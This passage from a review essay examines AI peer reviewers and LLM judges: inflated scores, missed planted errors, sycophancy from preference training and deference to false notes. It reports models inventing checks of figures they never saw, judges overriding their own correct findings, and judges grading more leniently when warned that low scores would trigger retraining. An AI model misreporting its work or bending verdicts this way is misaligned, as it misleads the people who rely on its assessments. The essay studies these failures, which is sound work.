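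It also explains only a small part of the overrating of weak papers. If the human average is 5.5, a perfect judge would give papers with a human score of 2.5 an average of about 3.5 (5.5 − 0.67 × 3). That is one point above the human score, whereas the models Akella and colleagues tested were wrong by 4.5 points or more on such papers.

Random noise largely cancels out across many papers, so it can't explain why models' average scores are two or three points higher than people's. A shared tendency among human reviewers to score too harshly could explain the gap. The scores don't rule this out, and a conference with few places may encourage harsh scoring.

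People's scores may also miss some of what makes a paper valuable. Akella and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b's scores had a correlation of 0.21 with the citations papers received over five years, compared with 0.14 for human scores. Both correlations are weak, and citations measure attention as much as quality. The set of papers may also have put people at a disadvantage because, according to its description, it included successful papers that reviewers had missed and unsuccessful ones they had liked, but not unsuccessful ones they had correctly scored low.

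Scores alone also can't show whether a generous model failed to notice real faults.

### Reviews written with AI help

*The AI Review Lottery* (2024) examined all 28,028 reviews of the 7,404 papers submitted to ICLR 2024 and estimated that at least 15.8 per cent were AI-assisted. When an AI-assisted review and a human review of the same paper gave different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher in 53.4 per cent of pairs.

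If AI help made no difference, the figure should be about 50 per cent. The difference from 50 per cent is small compared with the gaps of two points or more found when several models reviewed papers alone, but the two results measure different things. A reviewer may have used a model to write the whole review or only to correct the grammar, and could still choose the score in either case.

Many of the AI-assisted reviews may have involved only partial help. Demetrio and colleagues ran a different detector, Binoculars, on reviews from the same conference. It flagged only 217 of them, less than 1 per cent, although it flagged all of their own fully machine-written reviews. Different thresholds could also explain the gap between the two detectors.

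Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers, but not between reviewers. People who use a model may be busier, less expert or more lenient to begin with. Any AI-assisted reviews the detector missed would also be in the human group, making the two groups look more alike.

Assigning reviewers at random would solve the first of these problems. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), NeurIPS 2026 is running an experiment that does this with reviewers who agree to take part. Some work without a model, some use one however they like, and some use one in a structured way. The experiment can show how a model's help changes volunteers' reviews, but not what scores the model would give by itself.

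## Missed flaws and the decisions that follow

Researchers can test whether a model checks the papers it reviews by giving it a paper with a known error and looking for that error in the review. Zhuang and colleagues describe an early test by Liu and Shah, in which language models found the planted error in 7 of 13 computer science papers.

Most such tests count an error as found if the model identifies it in its review, even if the model then recommends acceptance. They can reveal superficial agreement, but not whether a model excuses a flaw it has found because the result is good.

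### Documented errors and planted ones

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected 91 real errors from 83 recent papers in fields from mathematics to medicine. Each error had led to a correction or a retraction, and the papers' own authors had admitted it. A model had to locate the error and describe it correctly.

The best of the ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1 per cent of the errors in an average run. In four runs combined, it found 62.6 per cent of the faulty equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. Only 6.1 per cent of its reports matched a documented error. Son and colleagues counted the rest as false alarms, although a few may have been real errors that nobody had recorded.

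Planted errors are easier to produce in large numbers. A model also can't find a newly planted error by searching the web, an advantage noted in *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which describes a benchmark of automatically inserted contradictions.

For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had two models alter papers accepted at ICML so that a key claim no longer held, which produced 713 flawed papers. They asked five models to look for the error and rank the passages most likely to contain it. GPT-5 did best, but its ten top-ranked passages included the error in only 39.1 per cent of the papers. The test gives no useful false-alarm rate, because with ten guesses at one error, most guesses had to be wrong.

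Four studies from 2026 looked for planted errors in reviews of whole papers:

- Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, used papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. A comment counted only if it quoted the altered passage and explained the error. When they audited 40 of the alterations by hand, 33 were clearly errors.
- Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from a wrong sign in a minor term to percentages that added up to more than 100. Three models voted on whether a review had found each one.
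- Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, partly by deleting essential information. A model compared the review comments with the list of errors.
- Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, after confirming that a reviewer could detect each one. A review had to identify both the location and the nature of the error.

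Two of the best performers were review tools built around language models. OpenAIReview has a model read a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary. SKEPTHICAL, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, combines several models with programs that check calculations and retrieve cited papers.

| Study | Best reviewer | Errors it found | Errors the weakest reviewer found |
|---|---|---|---|
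| Son and colleagues | o3 | 21% | 0.4% |
| Xi and colleagues | GPT-5 | 39% | 20% |
| Alharbi | Pixtral-Large, told to verify claims | 25% | 6% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 72% | 12% |
| Litvak | GPT-5.5 | 71% | 30% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | SKEPTHICAL | 71% | 1% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | GPT-5.5 | 81% | 2% |

These rates depend as much on how hard the errors are to spot as on the reviewer. Litvak's first set of errors was so obvious that the test couldn't separate the models, so he replaced it with subtler ones. The planted errors may also differ from the mistakes authors make themselves.

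### Whether newer models find more

The best detection rate was 21 per cent in early 2025 and between 71 and 81 per cent in every 2026 study except Alharbi's. However, the studies used different errors and counted them differently. A limited search found no rerun of the 2025 tests on newer models.

Comparisons within a single test are more reliable, and they show newer models finding more errors in some cases and fewer in others. Xi and colleagues first tried Claude Sonnet 3.7 but dropped it because it often found no errors, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 21.5 per cent. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.4 found 56 errors at its high reasoning setting and GPT-5.5 found 71, but Claude Opus 4.8 found 52, seven fewer than Claude Opus 4.6. Litvak warns against reading much into gaps of a few errors.

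Which model reviews a paper can matter more than how recent the model is. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three recent models the same one-sentence request for a referee report. In the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5 per cent of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9 per cent.

### Reviews without checks

Models often miss errors because they don't look for them. The best evidence comes from Zubeldia and colleagues, who tested Claude Opus 4.7 under two prompts in Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers.

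Given the one-sentence request, the agent read each astrophysics paper and wrote its report without running any scripts, and it found 28.8 per cent of the errors. The same model with the same tools found 61.0 per cent when it was given detailed reviewing instructions, and it wrote and ran 21 scripts across the papers. It was able to find many of the errors it had missed, but the simple request didn't lead it to do the work.

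Even with the detailed instructions and access to the cited papers, the agent never opened one. It found 26.7 per cent of the citation errors in astrophysics, while SKEPTHICAL, which has to retrieve the cited papers, found 46.7 per cent.

The two models Alharbi tested, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1 per cent of the errors under an ordinary prompt and 22.2 per cent when the prompt also told them to verify the paper's claims. Some of the misses therefore came from not checking the claims, but the models still missed 78 per cent of the errors with the added instruction. Both are older open models, so these rates probably understate what the best current models can do.

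Alharbi also found reviews describing checks that the models could not have made. Half of the text-only reviews described figures the models had never seen, although the models had instructions to write that the figures were "not assessable". Supplying the figures didn't help. Qwen's scores rose by 0.5 to 0.9 points, and both models found fewer errors under the ordinary prompt.

In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) tested whether reviewers reacted to bad reasoning in any way, rather than whether they made a particular comment. They altered 133 papers so that the claims no longer followed from the evidence, for instance by turning a correlation into a cause. They also made harmless changes, such as switching between American and British spelling. A reviewer that follows the argument should write a more critical review after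 the logic is broken than after a harmless change.

None of the twelve automatic reviewers showed a statistically significant difference in the content, tone or scores of their reviews. A simulated reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered its score did produce a clear difference, so the method could detect a reaction of that size.

The reviews varied so much anyway that a weaker reaction could have escaped notice. Reviews of an original paper and of a harmlessly edited copy shared only 27 to 57 per cent of their points. The models were also older, from the GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 generation. In the 2026 test by Nguyen and colleagues, OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 caught 70 per cent of the errors in reasoning and 83 per cent of the false claims, so the best tools can now detect faulty logic.

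Missing information remains difficult to detect. The eleven systems on Litvak's leaderboard together caught 93 of his 100 errors, and the seven they all missed were deletions. No system flagged the omission when he removed one paper's statement about preregistration, which records a study's plan in advance, and its assurance that the authors had reported every measure. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried several analyses and published the one that worked.

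Realistic scores don't guarantee that a model has checked the work, either. In the study by Żurawicki and colleagues, the scores from OpenReviewer, the small model trained on real reviews, were very close to people's scores in average and spread. When Zubeldia and colleagues tested it, it found only 1.1 per cent of the errors in astrophysics and 1.7 per cent in machine learning, the field it was trained in. It had apparently learned to imitate reviewers' scores but not to find the flaws they object to.

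### False alarms

A high detection rate is less impressive if the reviewer objects to everything. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting made 512 comments on ten papers and caught 71 errors. Nobody checked whether the remaining comments were right. Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure false alarms in their test with planted errors either.

Zubeldia and colleagues had the same systems review clean copies of the papers. On the astrophysics papers, fewer than 9 per cent of each system's criticisms were clearly false, except for the two small open models. On the machine learning papers, the rate reached 22.7 per cent for one of the large models. GPT-5.5 had the highest detection rate on those papers, and 9 of its 69 criticisms were false.

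These percentages are shares of individual comments, so they don't measure how often a reviewer would reject a sound paper. They may also be too low, because language models decided whether the general and citation criticisms were valid, and a model that readily accepts a plausible paper may readily accept a plausible criticism. Programs checked the mathematical criticisms and found 30 per cent false in astrophysics and 67 per cent in machine learning. Models judged only 3 per cent of the general criticisms false. Mathematical criticisms may be harder to get right, but the gap is large enough to make the 3 per cent doubtful.

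### Good comments, kind verdicts

The results are much more favourable when experts judge the criticisms that models make. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and, if it was, how important it was. Unless a correct criticism was too trivial to matter, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

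GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 per cent on a composite of the three criteria, compared with 48.2 per cent for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the top-rated human. The models made more incorrect criticisms than that reviewer, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of the issues they raised were not raised by any human reviewer.

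The instructions helped the models by limiting them to five criticisms per paper and requiring evidence. The human reviews averaged 8.8 criticisms and followed no such format. A reviewer that submits only its five best points should do well on average quality. The ratings also cover only the criticisms that reviewers made, so a review could score highly while missing the paper's worst flaw.

The models were repeatedly too critical of minor issues. A reviewer can do this and still be lenient, by complaining at length about small faults but approving a paper with a serious one.

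An unfinished study at the BMJ Group, a medical publisher, also favours the models. Alahdab, Franco and colleagues, in *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, compared reviews by five models, including GPT-4o and o3, with human reviews of the same submissions. An editor rated each review on the Review Quality Instrument, which consists of eight questions with answers from 1 to 5. These are the averages on three of them:

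| Quality of the review | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies strengths and weaknesses | 4.12 | 2.70 |
| Comments usefully on writing, organisation, tables and figures | 3.72 | 1.80 |
| Is constructive | 4.00 | 3.00 |

So far, a single editor has rated 25 model reviews and 10 human reviews of only five submissions. Alahdab and colleagues plan to include 200 submissions and a second editor. Even then, the ratings won't show whether a reviewer missed an error unless the editor knows about it independently, because a clear, constructive review can earn high marks even when the reviewer has approved an unsound paper.

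A model's comments may contain more information about quality than its score does. Nguyen and colleagues compared highly regarded machine-learning papers with poorly regarded ones, using citations, awards and reviewers' scores to form the two groups. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 made an average of 15.8 comments on the stronger papers and 22.2 on the weaker ones. When they paired a strong paper with a weak one, the weak paper received more comments 83 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The test left out the papers in the middle, which are the hardest to rank.

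Models can list a paper's weaknesses and still score it highly. In Alharbi's reviews, they listed the strengths and weaknesses of every paper and where each appeared, yet gave average scores of at least 7 even to papers that human reviewers had scored 3.4 on average.

### How leniency changes decisions

The harm from a lenient score depends on how people use it. Suppose six papers, A to F, deserve scores from 8 down to 3, and the pass mark is 6. One judge adds two points to every score. Another compresses the scale by giving each paper 6 points plus a fifth of the score it deserves. In a third case, the compressing judge also gives paper E an extra 0.45 points because someone has polished its prose.

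| Paper | Deserved score | Two-point bonus | Compressed | Compressed, E polished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| D | 5 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| E | 4 | 6 | 6.8 | 7.25 |
| F | 3 | 5 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

Only A, B and C deserve to pass, but the two-point bonus means D and E pass too. The ranking is still correct, so an editor with three places to fill would choose the right papers.

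With compression, all six papers pass. The order in the table is still correct, but only 0.2 points separate each paper from the next, so a small error can reverse two of them. If the judge has to give whole numbers, A gets an 8 and the others all get a 7. An editor who then filled the other two places at random would have a one in ten chance of picking B and C.

Polished prose adds 0.45 points to E and moves it above C and D into third place. The same 0.45 points would not change the order under the two-point bonus, because those papers would still be a full point apart. A preference for surface features therefore does the most damage when the judge also compresses its scores.

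*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a 2026 ICML position paper by Baumann and colleagues, found that rewriting papers raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45. It also found that AI reviews are too similar to one another, which matters because averaging several AI reviewers' scores won't remove a preference they share. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in the natural sciences and medicine, where two AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped by 21 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for two human reviewers.

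Lenient scores can make a fixed pass mark ineffective. In Alharbi's study, a model acting as editor read each paper with its two reviews and decided whether to accept it. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6 per cent of the time, the same rate as a simple rule that accepted any paper with an average score of 6 or more, so having a model read the paper again added no measurable accuracy. The rule must have accepted nearly every paper, since average scores were above 7 even for the weakest group.

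### What reviewers reward instead of soundness

A reviewer that doesn't check a paper's substance has to base its score on something else. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM-REVal* by having DeepSeek models write papers on the same topics as 100 human-written ICLR submissions. The models designed experiments but never ran them. Instead, they predicted the results and reported them as findings, in papers that looked like human work.

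DeepSeek-R1 then played the reviewers in a simulated conference. It scored the model-written paper higher in 66 per cent of the pairs and the human-written one higher in 26 per cent. Human judges of the same papers did not show this preference.

A reviewer can't easily tell from a well-written paper that nobody ran the experiments, so the high scores alone don't prove carelessness. But the human judges had the same difficulty and still didn't favour the model-written papers. *LLM-REVal* attributes the difference partly to style, since the model-written papers were more concise and their language was more varied and complex. DeepSeek models wrote and reviewed papers in the main experiment, so they may also have preferred text like their own.

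The reviewer had looked reasonably reliable in an earlier test on 100 human-written papers, half accepted and half rejected. It predicted the conference's decision correctly 73.7 per cent of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.50 with people's. Good results on human-written papers evidently don't guarantee good judgement of model-written ones.

The study also found that the reviews could be useful. A model revised papers that scored below 6 in response to the reviews, for up to six rounds. The revised papers got higher scores from the model, and human judges also thought they had improved. But some human-written papers that discussed risks or fairness kept getting low scores from the model after several revisions, although human judges considered them valuable. In these cases the model was biased against the papers, so lowering scores to correct for general leniency would have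 made the error worse.

Earlier, *Are We There Yet?* (Ye, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found cruder preferences when it tested model reviewers on papers from ICLR 2024. The models tended to give more favourable reviews to longer papers and to papers that the researchers attributed to well-known authors. On average, they rated a paper reduced to its title at least as highly as 42 per cent of complete papers.

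The models also took their criticisms from the papers themselves. Their reviews matched the limitations disclosed in the papers 4.5 times as closely as human reviews did. An author could therefore steer a review toward harmless faults by admitting to them, so a list of weaknesses that the paper already disclosed is poor evidence of scrutiny.

The effect of authorship may not have lasted, or may depend on the model. Alharbi presented the same papers with no author details, with affiliations to highly ranked institutions, or with affiliations to invented minor ones. Qwen's average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38, and neither model found significantly more errors under one condition than another. But Alharbi varied the institutions, while Ye and colleagues' 2024 test used the names of famous researchers. The models also gave nearly every paper a 7, so any favouritism would be hard to detect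 from their scores.

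## Why models lean toward approval

A model may approve flawed work because of how it uses the text in its prompt, how its developers trained it, or how someone worded the question. These explanations predict approval under different conditions, and researchers have tested some explanations much better than others.

### Learning from a text while doubting it

Markhasin's explanation begins with in-context learning. A model can learn from its prompt only if the text shapes its answer. A manuscript that describes an unfamiliar apparatus may be the model's only source of information about it. Markhasin argues that the model must therefore accept the text to some extent, and that doubting it at the same time takes harder reasoning. He compares this to the way children tend to take learning materials at face value.

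This is a conjecture that he doesn't test. It also has a gap, because a reviewer can accept a description without accepting the conclusion. For example, a reviewer can believe that the chemists packed a condenser with glass wool and still doubt that it separated the water. Models did this under Markhasin's long prompt, so learning from a text can at most make acceptance the default.

If he is right, models should accept unfavourable claims as readily as favourable ones. The models that learn best in context should also be the most credulous, and the bias should appear before any preference training.

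An experiment could test all three predictions. Researchers would add to each of several sound and flawed methods either the authors' assurance that the method was adequate or their admission that it was not. A model that accepts whatever it reads would follow both equally, while one that leans toward approval would follow the assurances more. Running the test on the same model before and after preference training would show what the training added. Comparing the results with models' scores on a separate task, such as learning an invented labelling rule from examples, would show whether better learners are more credulous.

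Two results fit the conjecture. Ye and colleagues found that model reviewers repeated the limitations that papers disclosed, which suggests that models accept unfavourable claims too. *FramingQA* (2026) reports that models gave inconsistent answers about the same fact when one version of the question named the correct answer and another named a wrong one. It attributes this to reasoning from a false assumption in the question, not to social pressure. Neither result shows that models accept claims because of their ability to learn from context.

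### How raters' choices become a habit

Preference training usually has three steps. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those choices and score new answers. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. If raters even slightly favor agreement, the language model can learn to agree.

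Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for such a liking in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's training data. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then predicted the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

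Each φ is +1, 0 or −1, depending on which answer has more of the feature. Each α is that feature's weight, and σ turns the sum into a probability. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, although raters favoured truthful answers too. No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points.

Optimisation can turn a preference of that size into a strong habit. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 56 per cent of the time. In the usual model of such choices, the difference in reward is ln(0.56 / 0.44), or about 0.24. Reinforcement learning commonly balances reward against a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the starting model. At the optimum:

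odds after = odds before × exp(reward difference / β)

With β at 0.1, the odds of the agreeable answer rise about elevenfold, so a model that initially gave it half the time would end up giving it 92 per cent of the time. Real training has many competing rewards and stops short of this optimum, so the example shows only that a weak preference can have a large effect.

Some forms of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning. But two forms decreased when Sharma and colleagues instead sampled up to 32 answers and kept the one the preference model scored highest. The model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

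Another of their experiments suggests that raters can reward agreement without feeling flattered. Crowd-workers without internet access compared a persuasive answer that endorsed somebody else's misconception with one that corrected it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Raters who can't check an answer may reward one that merely sounds right, so their superficial agreement can become part of the training signal.

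Sycophancy can also change quickly between versions of a product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too sycophantic, and later published a post-mortem. This case can't establish whether raters' preferences were the cause, because an update can change several parts of the training at once.

### Weaker evidence from newer preference data

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that the preference for agreement was weaker and less uniform than the simple account implies. They graded answers from three sets of human comparisons by how far each one validated the user's claim. The figures below are the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable, in percentage points:

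| Claims | Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement concerned valid claims, where agreement is appropriate. But in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, there was also a clear preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. Even from appropriate agreement, a model might learn to agree in general and not only when the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues couldn't test this because they didn't train models on these data.

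They did train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rewards from an LLM judge. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, another model wrote one marking scheme that favoured the value and one that favoured its opposite. The scheme favouring social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. After 1,000 training steps, models trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for models trained on the opposite schemes and 37.9 per cent for those trained on a neutral one.

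The gap grew steadily during training, and all 20 pairs differed in the same direction. But the researchers had chosen values likely to produce this effect, and 20 values picked at random produced effects in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant marking scheme can train a model to agree, but it doesn't show that marking schemes usually do.

### From the user's claims to somebody else's document

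When a model approves a third party's document, its tendency to please the user explains the approval only if the user seems to want it, or if the habit of approving has spread beyond cases where it pleases the user.

Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, then asked again after adding "I wrote this" or a statement that the user liked the text. Both additions made the feedback more positive, and saying that the user disliked the text made it more negative. The test measured the tone of the comments but not whether the assistants accepted more wrong solutions. A limited search found no repeat of the "I wrote this" test on current models.

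More recent evidence confirms that information about the user still affects how readily models agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of a user, followed by a message containing a doubtful claim. When the profile described the person the researchers had written the message for, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. The claims came from the users, so these results don't show how the models would treat a stranger's paper.

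Judge models can also be lenient toward third parties. *Context Over Content* reports that three judge models graded the same 1,520 answers from other models more leniently when the prompt warned that low scores would lead to retraining. The judges may have learned a reluctance to cause harm, or they may have taken the warning as a hint that the user wanted higher scores.

Telling a model that a statement came from a particular third party can make it judge the statement more harshly. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found that models agreed less with the same statements when the prompt attributed them to Chinese individuals. A general habit of agreeing would not produce this pattern.

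Preference training alone also can't explain why models differ so much. Developers train nearly all chat models this way, yet GPT-5.4 scored ICLR papers lower than people did, while Llama 3.3 70B scored them much higher. Verma and Landrum's values questionnaire didn't explain such differences either.

### What models read and what training rewards

A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection. Published papers mostly report successes, and rejected manuscripts often stay private. Reviews may also be polite even when critical. A model trained on such text could learn that approval usually follows anything that looks like a research paper. If so, it would be lenient even without a user to please, and it would give higher scores to papers with the surface features of successful ones.

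In *Surface or Substance?*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Al-Amodi (2026) tested whether numbers in an abstract affect the score a model gives it. GPT-4o mini gave 63 abstracts from ICLR 2024 scores out of 100. Removing numbers from 36 of them lowered their average score by 1.97 points, and adding numbers to the other 27 raised theirs by 1.64. The model's average scores were between 82 and 84 whether people had rated the full papers as rejections, borderline cases or acceptances.

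Al-Amodi suggests that the model learned to associate numbers with quality from its training text, but the experiment didn't examine or change that text. Some change in the score may also be reasonable, because an abstract that reports the size of an improvement gives a reviewer more information than one that reports only "improvement". The increase in score is less certain than the decrease because 26 of the 27 abstracts came from low-scoring papers and another language model wrote the additions.

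When the model explained its scores for the abstracts with added numbers, it also used the word "results" more often (61 times instead of 41) and "novel" less often (48 times instead of 63). It seems to have relied more on reported results to justify its scores. This is close to outcome-based justification, although an abstract gives a reviewer little information about methods to check.

OpenReviewer is better evidence that training text can set a model's threshold for approval. This small model was trained on real reviews, and its scores were close to those people gave, even though it found almost none of the planted errors.

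The supposed shortage of rejections also varies by field. ICLR publishes reviews of rejected papers, while *Nature Communications* does not. If the shortage causes leniency, models should be more lenient in fields where only accepted papers have public reviews. Comparing how models review equally flawed papers from both kinds of field would test this, provided the models had similar expertise in each.

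A different training effect could explain why models let a good result excuse a bad method. Developers often train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers. The model writes out its reasoning, and a program rewards the whole solution if the final answer is right. Faulty steps that happen to lead to the right answer earn the same reward as sound ones. A model trained this way might learn to accept a correct result regardless of the method.

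A limited search found no study that tested this effect on judging. Sheng and colleagues found that models often reach right answers through unsound steps, but producing such a solution is different from approving one. The test of fallacy oversight gives no clear support either. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, overlooked fewer flaws than newer models, but GPT-3.5 Turbo overlooked far more. A proper test would train two copies of one model, rewarding one for right answers and the other for sound steps, and then have both judge solutions that reach a right answer through bad reasoning.

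### Whether the question invites a yes

A model judging an answer should give opposite replies when asked whether the answer is truthful and whether it is untruthful. If the model tends to say "yes", it will approve too many answers under the first wording and reject too many under the second.

In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) put such paired questions to 14 judges. The judges assessed whether answers were truthful, text was toxic, sentences were grammatical, and responses gave usable help with a prohibited goal. Every judge sometimes contradicted itself. Averaged over the four tasks, GPT-5 did so on 5.8 per cent of items, Llama 3.3 70B on 7.9 per cent, and the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B on 66.3 per cent.

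The four Llama models leaned toward "yes" and the four OpenAI models toward "no", but most leanings were small. Llama 3.3 70B leaned 2.4 percentage points toward "yes", and GPT-5 leaned 1.4 points toward "no". The leaning also varied by task. After the researchers adjusted for each model's overall tendency, models tended to answer "no" to questions about truthfulness, the task most like reviewing.

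The effect of such wording is therefore too small to explain most of the leniency in capable judges. GPT-5 contradicted itself on only 5.6 per cent of the truthfulness items, so changing the predicate could have changed few of its verdicts, but most judges of programming feedback accepted more than three-quarters of the invalid comments. Changing one word in Demetrio and colleagues' prompt had a much larger effect, but that word was presumably an instruction about what kind of review to write, whereas the two questions in each of Hwang and colleagues' pairs call for the same judgement.

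### A lean toward "no" that depends on the comparison

Psychologists use the term acquiescence bias for people's tendency to agree with survey statements whatever the content. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for it with questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral version of a question offered two options, such as "Valid" or "Void". Other versions asked whether a clause was valid, or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was.

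Braun concludes that, in English, the models leaned toward the word "no", whether it meant agreement or disagreement. All five accepted fewer statements when he replaced the neutrally worded options with a plain yes-or-no question. GPT-4o chose the first option, such as "Valid", 63 per cent of the time in the neutral version but said "yes" only 37 per cent of the time. But the neutral version always listed that option first, so a preference for the first option could explain part of the drop.

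His evidence from the "disagree" question is weaker. He compared how many times the model answered "no" with how many times it chose the second option in the neutral version. But "no, I don't disagree" corresponds to the first option, so the two counts don't measure the same opinion.

Comparing the "agree" and "disagree" questions avoids this problem. A consistent model would say "yes" to one and "no" to the other, so its two rates of "yes" would average 50 per cent. Braun's counts for the 3,394 English questions give these rates:

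| Model | "Yes" to "agree" | "Yes" to "disagree" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

On this comparison, four of the five models leaned toward "yes" and GPT-4o was almost neutral. All five leaned toward "yes" in Polish, while the German results were mixed. Misreading may explain some of this, because a model that overlooked the word "disagree" would answer both questions the same way. It could explain the results for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma, but not for Llama 3.3 70B, whose answers to the two questions were very different.

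Whether a model leans toward "yes" or "no" therefore depends on the model, the language and the baseline. None of these tests shows that models generally favor "yes", and many of the questions did not involve approving work.

### When the context says the work failed

Submitted work is nearly always described as successful, so a model that deferred to any claim in its prompt would usually approve the work and appear biased toward approval. Falsely telling the model that good work has failed can distinguish deference from a bias toward approval.

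In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four judges that could use tools: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. The judges assessed whether AI agents had completed tasks such as repairing software, moving database records or checking claims on the web. To do this, the judges could inspect the agents' actions, run code and query databases. Automated checks supplied the correct verdicts.

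Each judge first assessed a run three times without any hint, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite verdict, and had the judge assess it three more times. The false note overturned up to 40 per cent of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task.

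In one case, an agent had to move 200 database rows. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and gave the run 0.99. When it was also given a note saying the run had failed, it confirmed the same 200 rows but lowered the score to 0.70 and failed the run. Giving weight to an expert's opinion is often reasonable, but here the judge had checked the result directly, which was better evidence than the note.

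On four of the five sets of tasks, notes claiming failure misled judges more than notes claiming success, the opposite of what we would expect if judges simply favoured positive verdicts. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, where false claims of success misled them more. Brown and colleagues suggest that judges may have seen this widely used benchmark in training, or that passing tests made it harder to persuade them that a repair had failed.

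The note's content mattered more than its presence. In a related task, where Sonnet 4.6 had to list the faults in failed runs, a note asserting that a fault was present affected the list far more than an instruction to check for that fault. Confident wording had more effect than hedged wording, and a domain expert's opinion had more than another LLM judge's. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as irrelevant text of the same length. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports a related problem, in which scores from earlier evaluations compromise a judge's independence.

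Brown and colleagues also had three models compare each overturned verdict with the judge's original assessment to see how the judge went wrong. The three models classified 67 per cent of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75 per cent of Opus's as over-trust, meaning the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then overrode it to match the note. The two open models more often stopped checking early or invented evidence. These classifications are less certain than the reversals because they rely on models' readings of what the judges wrote, and a judge's stated reasons may not have produced its verdict.

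The Claude judges' reversals were somewhat more common in longer investigations. This doesn't show that checking makes a judge more deferential, because difficult cases may both need more steps and be easier to overturn.

A research paper's claims may influence a judge less than these notes did. The notes had roughly half the effect when the researchers placed them in the record of the agent's work instead of in the judge's instructions. An author's assurances are also part of the work under review, and a judge has more reason to discount them because the author has an interest in the verdict.

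### Which cause explains which part

Deference to claims in the prompt is the cause of superficial agreement with the best experimental support. It explains why plausible explanations made judges accept more answers, whether right or wrong, and why a false report of failure could make a judge reject good work. Markhasin's in-context learning account may explain the deference, but nobody has shown that the ability to learn from a text causes it.

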